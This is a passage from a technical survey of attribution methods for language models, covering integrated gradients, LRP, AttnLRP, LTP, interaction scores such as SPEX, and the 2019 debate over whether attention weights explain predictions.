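The scores also depend on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that has a prediction score near zero and contains no signal. The toy example shows why a score of zero alone is not enough.

| Baseline | Its score | "not" | "fascinating" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty text) | 0 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| not | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| fascinating | 2 | −3 | 0 |

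The empty text and the text "not" both score 0, but using them as baselines leads to opposite conclusions about "fascinating". When "not" is the baseline, that word never changes along the path, so it gets no attribution.

For images, a black picture is a natural baseline and a valid input. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use zero embeddings, which don't correspond to any actual text. They argue that zero is a reasonable stand-in for an unimportant word because training tends to leave such words with small embeddings. Other analysts use padding tokens, which developers normally add to make texts equally long.

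The path has the same problem. Halfway along it, every embedding lies midway between its baseline and the embedding of a real word. The model has probably never processed such an input in training, yet its gradients there count as much as those near the real sentence.

Integrated gradients can explain two scorers differently even when they give every real text the same score. Suppose a second scorer calculates S = 2F − 3N²F. In any real text N is 0 or 1, so N² = N and the score matches the original. But integrated gradients now gives "not" −2 and "fascinating" +1, instead of −1.5 and +0.5. The difference comes entirely from values between 0 and 1, which no real text can produce. Implementation invariance does not prevent this, because the two functions differ at those values. Shapley values calculated by deleting words are the same for both scorers.

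### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works with the network's own units, or neurons. It starts with the prediction score as the relevance of the output and moves back one layer at a time. The basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ wⱼᵢxᵢ / (zⱼ + ε) ] · Rⱼ.

Here xᵢ is the value of neuron i, wⱼᵢ is the weight of its connection to neuron j in the next layer, and zⱼ is the total that neuron j receives. Neuron i gets the same share of j's relevance as it contributed to j's total. The small number ε prevents division by zero. Relevance passes unchanged through a function with one input and one output, such as ReLU.

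A small network can reproduce the toy scorer for all four combinations of the two words. It has one hidden neuron, h = ReLU(N + F − 1), which is active only when both words are present, and its output is S = 2F − 3h. For the full sentence, LRP proceeds as follows, ignoring ε:

1. The output has relevance −1. Its total consists of 2 from "fascinating" and −3 from h, so these amounts become their relevance.
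2. The relevance of −3 passes through the ReLU unchanged.
3. The total inside h is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Each word contributed 1 and the constant contributed −1, so each word gets −3 and the constant gets +3.
4. "Not" ends with −3, and "fascinating" with 2 − 3 = −1.

The relevance in each layer still adds up to −1, but only if the constant's +3 is included. Achtibat and colleagues call this property conservation. They mention the option of dividing a constant's share equally among the inputs, which here gives −1.5 and +0.5 and reverses the sign of the score for "fascinating".

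DeepLIFT uses a baseline and divides up changes instead of totals. In the notation of Sun and colleagues, with a bar for values under the baseline and zⱼᵢ for what neuron i contributes to neuron j,

rᵢ = Σⱼ [ (zⱼᵢ − z̄ⱼᵢ) / (Σₖ zⱼₖ − Σₖ z̄ⱼₖ) ] · rⱼ.

The sums over k cover everything that feeds into neuron j. Compared with the empty text, the total inside h rises from −1 to 1, and each word accounts for half of the rise. The constant drops out because it is the same in both runs. The relevance of −3 therefore splits into −1.5 for each word, and the final scores are −1.5 for "not" and +0.5 for "fascinating".

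Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP and DeepLIFT violate implementation invariance. They construct two networks that, for non-negative inputs, compute ReLU(x₁ − 1 − x₂) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂). The outputs are always equal, but with x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 and a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT's rule gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in one network and 2 and −1 in the other. This is a defect if an explanation should describe only how inputs relate to outputs. It matters less to someone studying how a particular network reaches its result, and Sun and colleagues consider it an advantage of LRP that it shows how relevance moves through the layers.

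The 2021 review also shows that the choice of method changes which words are highlighted. For a negative film review, integrated gradients marked "bad", "sucks" and "hate", while DeepLIFT and gradient times input highlighted quite different words. Sun and colleagues considered the integrated gradients result correct, but they judged it by which words look meaningful, which is a test of plausibility, not faithfulness. They warn that integrated gradients is not always better and recommend using several methods.

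### Adapting relevance rules to transformers

Researchers developed the original LRP rules for simpler networks. Current language models are transformers, which contain operations that these rules do not handle well.

One is the multiplication of two quantities that both depend on the input, as in the toy term −3NF. Gradient times input assigns the full −3 to both words. A rule that conserves relevance must divide the −3 between them, and an equal split again gives total scores of −1.5 and +0.5.

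Another is the softmax function, which transformers use to set the attention weights. Even if all its inputs are 0, softmax returns 1/n for each of n tokens, so part of its output comes from no input at all. According to Achtibat and colleagues, most earlier variants of LRP forced this part onto the inputs and could become numerically unstable. Their method, AttnLRP, lets a constant absorb it. The rule is

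Rᵢ = xᵢ · (R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ),

where xᵢ is an input of softmax, sᵢ is the matching output, and R′ is the relevance arriving from the layer above.

Some early versions of LRP for transformers avoided such problems by leaving out parts of the model. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) found that they applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the multi-layer perceptron, the other main component of each layer.

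AttnLRP needs about as much computation as one ordinary backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient implementation of the same approach, which calculates gradient times input as usual but with modified slopes at the difficult operations. Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on models including Llama 2 and Mixtral 8x7b, and reported that it was more faithful than existing methods, including those that remove words. They developed the method, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence.

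### Layer-wise Target Propagation

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, present a recent method in the same family, LTP. It explains the logit of one output token in four steps:

1. Run the model once and store the intermediate values.
2. Take the vector that the model uses to calculate the target token's logit from its last layer.
3. Carry this vector back through every layer, so that each input position ends up with its own version of it.
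4. Multiply each token's embedding by the vector at its position and add up the products, which gives the attribution score.

Step 4 has the same form as gradient times input, with the transported vector in place of the gradient. Step 3 is the main novelty. It separates content pathways, which carry information forward, from control pathways, which regulate how much of it passes. The standard setting weights both kinds equally.

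To test the scores, Jantsch and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and recorded the probability of the correct answer. They then kept only those tokens and replaced the rest. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the table gives the second result minus the first, each summarised over different numbers of tokens. Higher values are better.

| Method | Factual statements (Known 1000) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2.0) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
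|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The plain gradient did worse than random scores on two of the three tasks. LTP did best on all three, although a simple average of attention weights came close on reading comprehension, at 72.40.

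Jantsch and colleagues write that this ordering holds for other models, but their figures contain exceptions. On factual statements with Qwen3-4B, the rival method DePass scored 20.50 and LTP scored 15.83. On film reviews with Llama-2-7B, averaged attention weights scored higher than LTP, 31.85 to 26.32. All results come from a single run. The comparison also omits AttnLRP, the method most similar to LTP and the source of its treatment of softmax, so it does not show whether LTP improves on AttnLRP.

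LTP's scores do not add up to the logit either. The normalised gap at the input was 0.73, where 0 would mean that the scores add up exactly. This is better than the 1.01 for gradient times input, but an LTP score is still not a precise share of the logit. Because LTP explains logits, it also misses parts of the model that work by suppressing competing answers.

### How these methods compare with removing words

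The table assumes a text of 100 tokens.

| Method | Access required | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Prediction scores only | 101 forward |
| Gradient times input | Gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward |
| LRP, AttnLRP, LTP | All layers, and a rule for each operation | 1 forward, 1 backward |

DeepLIFT needs the same access as LRP and one extra forward run for the baseline.

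LRP needs new rules when developers change a model's design, and an unsuitable rule can produce misleading scores without any error message. Removal methods need no such rules, and they also work through an API.

The internal methods are much faster on long texts. Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP with activation patching, which overwrites one component at a time and reruns the model for each. On the reading-comprehension data, LTP took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371 seconds, with similar peak memory use. On short texts, integrated gradients isn't faster than leave-one-out, which needs fewer runs.

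Gradient and relevance methods also use no random sampling, so they give essentially the same scores each time for the same model, input and settings, whereas LIME's scores vary with its sample. The scores can still be wrong, however, and Madsen and colleagues cite experiments in which the faithfulness of integrated gradients depended on the task. The LTP tests suggest that it depends on the model too. On reading comprehension, integrated gradients scored 61.61 for Llama-3.1-8B, 47.31 for Mistral-7B and 8.60 for Qwen3-4B.

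Removal methods also have a security weakness. Madsen and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer can build a model that behaves acceptably on altered inputs and unacceptably on real ones. Explanations from LIME and SHAP would then reflect the acceptable behaviour. An auditor who suspects this should obtain the model and also examine its gradients at the real input.

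## When is the explanation a phrase rather than a word?

Words often affect a prediction jointly, and a list with one score per word cannot show this. In "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" each sound negative, but together they express praise. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this sentence to show that methods such as SHAP give both words positive scores. Those scores have a basis, because masking "never" turns the prediction negative, but they could lead a reader to think the model treats "fails" as praise wherever it occurs.

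The toy scorer has the same problem. The **interaction** between two words is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not explain:

S(both) − S("fascinating" only) − S("not" only) + S(neither) = −1 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −3.

If the two words acted independently, the full sentence would score 2 instead of −1.

The scorer S = 0.5F − 1.5N has no interaction, but it also gives the full sentence −1, with the same Shapley values of −1.5 for "not" and +0.5 for "fascinating". In this scorer "not" lowers the score of every text that contains it, while in the original it only matters next to "fascinating". A reader therefore cannot tell from the Shapley values which kind of model made the prediction. For the original scorer, leave-one-out gives −3, but it assigns this score to "not" alone and does not show that it depends on a second word.

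### Removing a whole phrase

The simplest remedy is to treat a phrase as one unit and remove it whole. Removing "not fascinating" leaves "the movie is", which scores 0, so the phrase gets −1 − 0 = −1. The leave-one-out scores of the two words add up to −4 because they count the interaction of −3 twice. Removing the phrase whole counts it once, which gives −4 − (−3) = −1.

This also works for the scorer that gives −1 to any review containing "dull" or "boring". Each word gets 0 under leave-one-out, but a span that contains both gets −1. The interaction is +1, opposite in sign to the effect of either word alone, because the words are redundant.

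"Movie is not fascinating" also gets −1, so an analyst needs a rule for choosing between overlapping spans, such as taking the shortest. Spans are also a poor fit for words that are far apart. If "dull" opens a long review and "boring" closes it, any span containing both covers nearly the whole text. Finding such combinations requires testing sets of words from anywhere in the text, and the number of sets grows much faster with text length than the number of spans.

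| Words in the text | Spans | Pairs | Sets of up to five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 31 |
| 20 | 210 | 190 | 21,699 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 4,950 | about 79 million |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 499,500 | about 8.3 × 10¹² |

### Scores for pairs of words

The Shapley Interaction Index repeats the four-way comparison above with every combination of the other words present and takes a weighted average of the results. In the toy example, the other words change nothing, so the index for "not" and "fascinating" is −3. As with Shapley values, computing the index exactly takes too many model runs for long texts.

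Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, avoid this by using gradients. Their method, Integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients twice. The first application gives word i a score, and the second measures how much word j contributed to that score. For two different words the result is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²S(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ.

The second derivative measures how the slope for one word changes as the other word changes. In the toy scorer it is −3 everywhere, and the average of αβ is 1/4, so the pair gets −0.75 in each direction.

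| | "not" | "fascinating" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| "fascinating" | −0.75 | +1.25 |

Each row adds up to its word's integrated gradients score, and the whole table adds up to −1. Janizek and colleagues call the second property interaction completeness. They interpret each diagonal entry as a word's main effect, with its interactions subtracted. This interpretation fails in the toy example, because "not" gets a main effect of −0.75 although it does nothing by itself. The two cells for the pair contain only half of the −3, and the diagonal contains the rest.

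The method can still reveal differences between models. Janizek and colleagues compared two sentiment models on "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, predicted Positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler convolutional network predicted Negative with 97.6% confidence, and most of its interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". The pair scores suggest why only DistilBERT handled the negation.

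Networks built from ReLU functions need an adjustment first, because their output consists of linear pieces. The second derivative of each piece is zero, so every interaction would come out as zero. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, without retraining the network. Their method was slower than the alternatives when the input had few features but faster when it had many. They estimated that even a sampled version of the Shapley index would take 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 inputs with 500 features each.

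### Building up phrases step by step

Pair scores do not show how small phrases combine into larger ones. A hierarchy shows this by scoring each word, then short phrases, and finally the full sentence. This requires a way to measure a phrase's own contribution, separate from its context.

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, proposed contextual decomposition for LSTMs, which read a text word by word and update a list of numbers, the hidden state, after each one. The calculation has these steps:

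1. Choose a phrase, and split the hidden state into a part β that comes from the phrase alone and a part γ that involves anything else.
2. At each word, rewrite the network's curved functions as sums with one term per input. Each term is an average over the possible orders of the inputs, as in Shapley values.
3. Multiply out the products in the network. Products of phrase-only terms mostly go into β, and products that involve other words go into γ.
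4. After the last word, convert β into a score for each class.

Applied to the toy scorer, the same bookkeeping gives:

| Phrase | From the phrase alone | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| "fascinating" | +2 | −3 |
| "not" | 0 | −1 |
| "not fascinating" | −1 | 0 |

To build a hierarchy from the bottom up, a method starts with single words and repeatedly merges the two neighbours with the strongest interaction until it reaches the full sentence. In the toy example, "not" and "fascinating" merge first because every other pair of neighbours has an interaction of 0. The reader then sees a positive word become part of a negative phrase. Other methods work from the top down and split the sentence where the interaction is weakest.

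Murdoch and colleagues tested contextual decomposition on phrases such as "used to be my favorite" in Yelp reviews. It scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Leave-one-out, integrated gradients and gradient times input all failed to score "favorite" as positive. Murdoch and colleagues count this as a failure of the older methods, but a negative leave-one-out score can be correct for a positive word, as it was for "fascinating". They also judged the scores against the words' typical sentiment, taken from a simpler model, which gives little evidence of whether the scores are faithful to the LSTM.

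The split between β and γ is also an approximation when words interact non-linearly, and the method must decide how much credit for an interaction belongs to the phrase, as *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) explains. Later researchers extended the method to other kinds of network, including transformers (in a version called CD-T).

### The smallest set of words that is enough

A method can look for a few words that are enough to determine the prediction, instead of giving scores. Anchors, a 2018 method from the team behind LIME, looks for words that, when left in place, keep the prediction the same in at least, say, 95% of altered texts.

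In the toy example, suppose each word has a 50% chance of removal unless it is fixed in place. If only "not" is fixed, the score is below 0 half the time, because "fascinating" remains half the time. Fixing only "fascinating" gives the same rate. Fixing both always keeps the score below 0, so the anchor is "not" and "fascinating" together.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, developed a related method that finds **sufficient input subsets**. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) restates the conditions for a collection of such sets, which may not overlap:

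- With all other words masked, each set alone keeps the prediction score at or above a chosen threshold.
- No smaller part of a set does so.
- The words outside all the sets do not reach the threshold.

For a review that contains "dull" and "boring", the collection has two sets of one word each, because either word is enough.

Carter and colleagues find the sets by backward selection. The procedure repeatedly masks the remaining word whose removal lowers the model's score least, until every word is masked. It then restores the words in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold. Finding the first set in a 100-word text takes about 5,050 model runs, far fewer than testing all 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets would take. But the search considers only one word at a time, so it can miss a smaller set.

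A sufficient set also doesn't guarantee the prediction once other words are added. For "the movie is fascinating", the word "fascinating" is enough for a Positive prediction when everything else is blank, but adding "not" would reverse it. Anchors misses this too if its altered texts never add "not". Models can make confident predictions on nearly blank texts that make no sense to people.

### Searching for interactions in long texts

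Earlier software for interaction scores could handle about 20 words. SPEX can handle about 1,000 because it assumes that only a few interactions matter. It describes the model's scores for all masked versions of a text with one formula:

S(m) = Σ (−1)^|m ∩ k| · F(k).

Here m is the set of words left unmasked, the sum runs over every set of words k, and |m ∩ k| is the number of words in k that remain. Each coefficient F(k) is added when that number is even and subtracted when it is odd. This is a form of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into simple components.

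In the toy example, only four of the 32 coefficients are nonzero: 0.25 for the empty set, 0.75 for "not", −0.25 for "fascinating" and −0.75 for the pair. For the full sentence, the terms sum to 0.25 − 0.75 + 0.25 − 0.75 = −1. Without the pair's term, the total would be −0.25, the value the unweighted linear fit predicted in the LIME example.

SPEX finds the large coefficients without testing every set:

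1. It chooses masked texts so that the coefficients fall into groups and each group yields only the sum of its members. The standard settings use 256 groups.
2. Since few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one large coefficient.
3. To identify the set of words it belongs to, SPEX repeats the runs with certain words switched between present and masked. A coefficient changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of words in its set, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the set. The switches follow an error-correcting code, which engineers also use to recover messages from noisy signals.
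4. SPEX subtracts the coefficients it has found, which leaves more groups with a single large one, and tries again.

With fixed settings, the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the text's length. A text of 100 words already needs about 20,000 runs, but one of 1,000 words needs only 1.5 times as many.

Kang and colleagues found that SPEX predicted model outputs for masked texts up to 20% better than single-word methods on long inputs. They also used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, with the necessary sentences marked by people. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction was exactly the three that people had marked. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the human labels only list sentences, while SPEX returns combinations of them. The match therefore confirms that SPEX found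 the right sentences, but not that people would combine them in the same way.

In another experiment, Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people and there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave both occurrences of "trolley" the most harmful scores. SPEX found a harmful interaction between four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have been responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. The four-word interaction fits that idea better than the SHAP scores do, but testing it would require rewording the puzzle and checking whether the error disappears.

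ProxySPEX needs fewer runs of the model because it uses a pattern in the interactions. Butler and colleagues noticed that when a set of words has a large coefficient, the sets formed by removing one of its words usually do too. Among the largest coefficients, this held for more than 80% of the smaller sets, although they checked only 20 examples from each of two tasks. ProxySPEX masks words at random, runs the model, and trains gradient boosted trees to predict the model's scores. Gradient boosted trees are many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and they learn such nested patterns well. ProxySPEX then calculates the coefficients from the trees and keeps the largest, about 200 in the paper's tests.

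On a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for equally accurate results. It was only about three times as fast for the sentiment model and five times as fast for the captioning model, because fitting the trees also takes time. Both methods can fail when a prediction depends on many interactions at once, and a reader still has to make sense of a long list of word combinations.

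### Linking a claim to its evidence

Some tasks give the model two texts to compare. In fact-checking these are a claim and a piece of evidence, and the correct answer depends on how they match. Sun's thesis illustrates this with the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. The evidence places them in Los Angeles County, California. The thesis gives possible highlights of three kinds:

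| Type of explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| Single tokens | "Rodney", "California", "USA" |
| Token pairs | "Rodney" and "Rodney"; "USA" and "California" |
| Span pairs | "Rodney King riots" and "Rodney King riots"; "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County" |

Unlike the single tokens, the token pairs show that the model matched something, but the pair "USA" and "California" is hard to interpret without the surrounding words. The span pairs come closest to an argument that a person would give. Hierarchies that merge neighbours cannot produce span pairs, because the two phrases are in different texts.

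The number of candidates is again a problem. A claim of 10 tokens and evidence of 40 tokens have 400 token pairs between them, but 45,100 span pairs. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) therefore builds span pairs from token pairs. Each token is a point in a network, and each pair's score is the strength of the link between its two tokens. The Louvain community-detection algorithm then groups strongly linked tokens. Within a group, neighbouring tokens from the same text form a span, and the scores of the token pairs inside a span pair determine its score.

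Ray Choudhury and colleagues also collected human explanations for comparison. Three annotators linked matching phrases in each of 7,071 examples and labeled the relation, such as synonym or antonym. For "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", they would link "two women" to "two men" as antonyms. The annotators saw the correct answer first, so their links explain that answer and not necessarily the model's prediction.

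### Single tokens, token pairs and span pairs compared

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared the three types directly. They used two fairly small transformers, BERT-base and BART-base, on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They computed scores for all three types with Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients, which makes 12 combinations of model, dataset and technique. Since a span pair contains more tokens than a single highlight, they matched the number of tokens across the types.

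The table shows how often each type did best.

| Property | Single tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness: removing the highlighted tokens changes the prediction | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Sufficiency: the highlighted tokens alone preserve the prediction | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Agreement with the tokens that people marked | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Simulatability: the highlights help a second model predict the first model's output | 2 | 0 | 10 |

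The simulatability row is based on the detailed scores, although the paper's text counts nine wins for span pairs. The paper also measured complexity, which is low when a few scores stand out from the rest. Single tokens and span pairs were about equally complex, and token pairs were usually more complex.

The main trade-off is between comprehensiveness and agreement with people. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein attribute it to the extra words that make a span readable. In "the most populous county in the USA", a person would naturally mark "the" and "in", but these words may have little effect on the model. When explanations have the same number of tokens, such words take the place of others that matter more. The Louvain algorithm could also be the cause, since Sun et al. used it for every span pair, and a better way of forming spans might reduce the loss of comprehensiveness.

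The advantage in human agreement is less certain than it looks in the table. For BERT on SNLI, the best span-pair score was 78.26%, but randomly chosen span pairs reached 76.96%, probably because annotators marked most of the words in these short sentences. Span pairs beat their random baseline in only seven of the 12 combinations, and single tokens beat theirs in only two. Agreement was lower on complete span pairs, which also requires matching the right phrases with each other. The best score for BERT on SNLI was 57.40%, compared with 33.82% for random pairs.

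In the simulatability test, span pairs improved the second model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by up to 7.9 points, but single tokens with Shapley values produced the largest gain, 8.3 points. The second model was a neural network standing in for a human reader, so these gains do not show that people would understand the prediction better. The tests also did not include large generative models. For small classifiers of the kind tested, single tokens are the safer choice for finding words whose removal changes the prediction, while span pairs are better for showing which parts of a claim and its evidence may belong together.

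## Can a model point to the words it used?

Removal and gradient methods calculate a highlight for models that weren't designed to provide one. Some models supply the highlight themselves. Many networks contain attention weights, which look like ready-made attribution scores. Researchers have also trained models to pick out a few words and predict from those alone. Users can also ask a chatbot which words decided its answer.

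### How attention weights arise

The main dispute about attention took place in 2019 and concerned fairly small networks that read a text, weight its parts and then classify it. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, describe the calculation in these steps:

1. An encoder reads the text and produces a list of numbers for each token, its hidden state hₜ.
2. A similarity function compares each hidden state with a query Q and returns one number. In question answering, the query represents the question. One common function is hₜ · Q / √m, where m is the length of both lists.
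3. Softmax converts these numbers into attention weights α₁ to αₙ, which are positive and add up to 1.
4. The network multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds up the results: h = Σ αₜhₜ.
5. A final layer turns h into a prediction.

Suppose step 2 gives a score of 2 to "not", 1 to "fascinating" and 0 to the other three words of the running example. Softmax then gives "not" a weight of about 0.56, "fascinating" 0.21 and each of the others 0.08. A heatmap of these weights would emphasise "not", but it could not show whether "not" counted for or against Positive, because attention weights are never negative.

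The weights apply to hidden states rather than to words. In a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, every hidden state can carry information from the whole sentence. In the extreme case, the encoder computes the final score of −1 and stores it in all five hidden states. The weighted sum is then −1 whatever the weights are, and a heatmap that emphasises "the" fits the prediction as well as one that emphasises "not".

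### The case against attention weights

Jain and Wallace argued that if attention explains a prediction, its weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on film reviews, tweets, news, hospital records, question answering and pairs of sentences.

The comparison with other measures uses Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives average values for one class of each dataset. The averaging network processes each word separately, so its hidden states do not mix words.

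| Dataset | Attention and gradient, recurrent network | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent network | Attention and gradient, averaging network |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 20 Newsgroups messages | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital records (anemia) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

In the recurrent networks, gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention. Agreement with attention was much higher in the averaging network, which suggests that the weaker agreement in the recurrent networks is largely due to the encoder mixing words together, as Jain and Wallace suspected.

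They then changed the attention weights in trained networks and kept everything else the same. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for the set of weights most different from the original that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 in question answering. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the prediction stayed at 0.01. Many texts had alternative weights that were almost as different from the original as the measure allows.

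The clearest exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records. When the network detected the disease, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test of attention. They tested only whether the weights rank the hidden states, rather than the original words, by their effect on the final decision. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

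Some of their networks weight whole sentences in the last attention layer. Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84.2% to 89.6% of test texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. This is partly because several sentences may each reveal the topic, a redundancy like that of "dull" and "boring".

Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one after another until the decision changed. With a good ranking, this should happen early. They ranked the items by attention weight, by the gradient with respect to that weight, by the product of the two, and at random. Attention usually beat the random order. However, in all 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient order changed the decision first in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In networks without an encoder, attention did about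 as well as the gradient or better, which again suggests that the mixing of words is the cause.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the way Jain and Wallace altered the weights. A network learns its attention together with its other layers, so the replacement weights may be ones that no trained network would produce. Jain and Wallace had also searched for new weights separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, each with its own weight, and the prediction is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many combinations of weights give the same prediction.

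Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In the first, they trained networks with equal attention weights on every token. This barely reduced accuracy on two news datasets, so they dropped those datasets, reasoning that attention can't explain a prediction that doesn't need it.

In the second, they trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much the weights vary from that alone. The weights varied surprisingly little for short film-review sentences (SST) but a lot for records without diabetes, which makes the alternatives Jain and Wallace found for those records less remarkable.

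The third test imposed the weights from a trained LSTM on a simpler network that sees each word without its context. If the weights are arbitrary, they should not improve that network's predictions.

The fourth test produced alternative weights by training a whole new network, the adversary. Its training minimised

TVD(new prediction, old prediction) − λ · KL(new weights, old weights),

where TVD and KL measure how far apart two distributions are, and λ sets how strongly the training rewards different weights. The adversary therefore has to work for all texts with one set of parameters. The table gives F1 scores, and its last row shows what happened when the adversary's weights guided the simpler network.

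| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, its own weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simpler network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simpler network, its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simpler network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
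| Simpler network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler network performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. On three of the four datasets, the adversary's weights made it perform considerably worse. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures some real information about which words matter.

The result shows that the weights point to words that are useful for the task, but not that the LSTM relied on those words. There is reason to doubt that it did, because on IMDb the adversary scored as well as the original LSTM (0.905) and made nearly the same predictions, even though its weights were very different and a poor guide to the useful words. A network can evidently work well while its attention is misleading. The diabetes results are weaker evidence of this, because the adversary's score there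 had fallen to 0.690.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that such adversaries exist, and that researchers should therefore be cautious about treating attention as the only correct explanation of a prediction. But they argue that Jain and Wallace exaggerated how easy it is to change the weights.

The two sides also meant different things by "explanation". For Jain and Wallace, an explanation identifies the words responsible for the output, so two very different heatmaps for the same prediction cannot both be right. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention provides *an* explanation, not *the* explanation. If a plausible account is enough, a second one is not a problem, and only human judges can say whether the account is convincing. They agree that demanding a unique explanation makes sense for readers who want faithfulness.

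### Attention after the dispute

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argued that both camps had observed something true, because attention is interpretable in some tasks and not in others. Other researchers tried to make attention a more faithful explanation. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists proposals such as training attention to concentrate on fewer words, or accounting for the size of the vectors that the weights multiply, since a small vector adds little to the result even if its weight is large. The same paper cites two other researchers who asked why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention when saliency methods already exist.

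Some developers still use attention in this way. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a legal model that assigns attention weights to the sentences of a case. The paper agrees with Wiegreffe and Pinter, but also checks the weights by removing the sentences with the highest attention and observing how the predictions change. This is a sensible compromise because attention identifies candidate sentences with little computation, and the removal test then provides evidence of whether they affect the prediction.

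With today's transformers, someone also has to decide how to combine many sets of attention weights. Each attention layer has several sets, called heads, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 sets. A simple average did well in some of the tests in Layer-wise Target Propagation but not all, so the 2019 experiments are still a good reason to test attention weights before relying on them.

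### Selecting a rationale and predicting from it

Attention gives every word some weight, so even a word with a weight of 0.01 can affect the result. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, proposed a stricter design in which the model first selects a **rationale**, an excerpt that serves as the evidence, and then predicts from the excerpt alone. It has two parts:

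- The selector (which they call the generator) reads the whole text and decides for each word whether to keep it. The choice zₜ is 1 for a kept word and 0 for a removed one.
- The predictor (their encoder) receives only the kept words and makes the prediction.

Nobody tells the selector which words are right. Both parts train together to minimise

(prediction − correct value)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|.

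The first term penalises wrong predictions, and the second penalises the number of words kept. The third penalises each switch between kept and removed words, which discourages scattered selections. In the running example, "not fascinating" has two words and one switch, so the second and third terms add up to 2λ₁ + λ₂. For "movie … fascinating", which has two words but three switches, they add up to 2λ₁ + 3λ₂.

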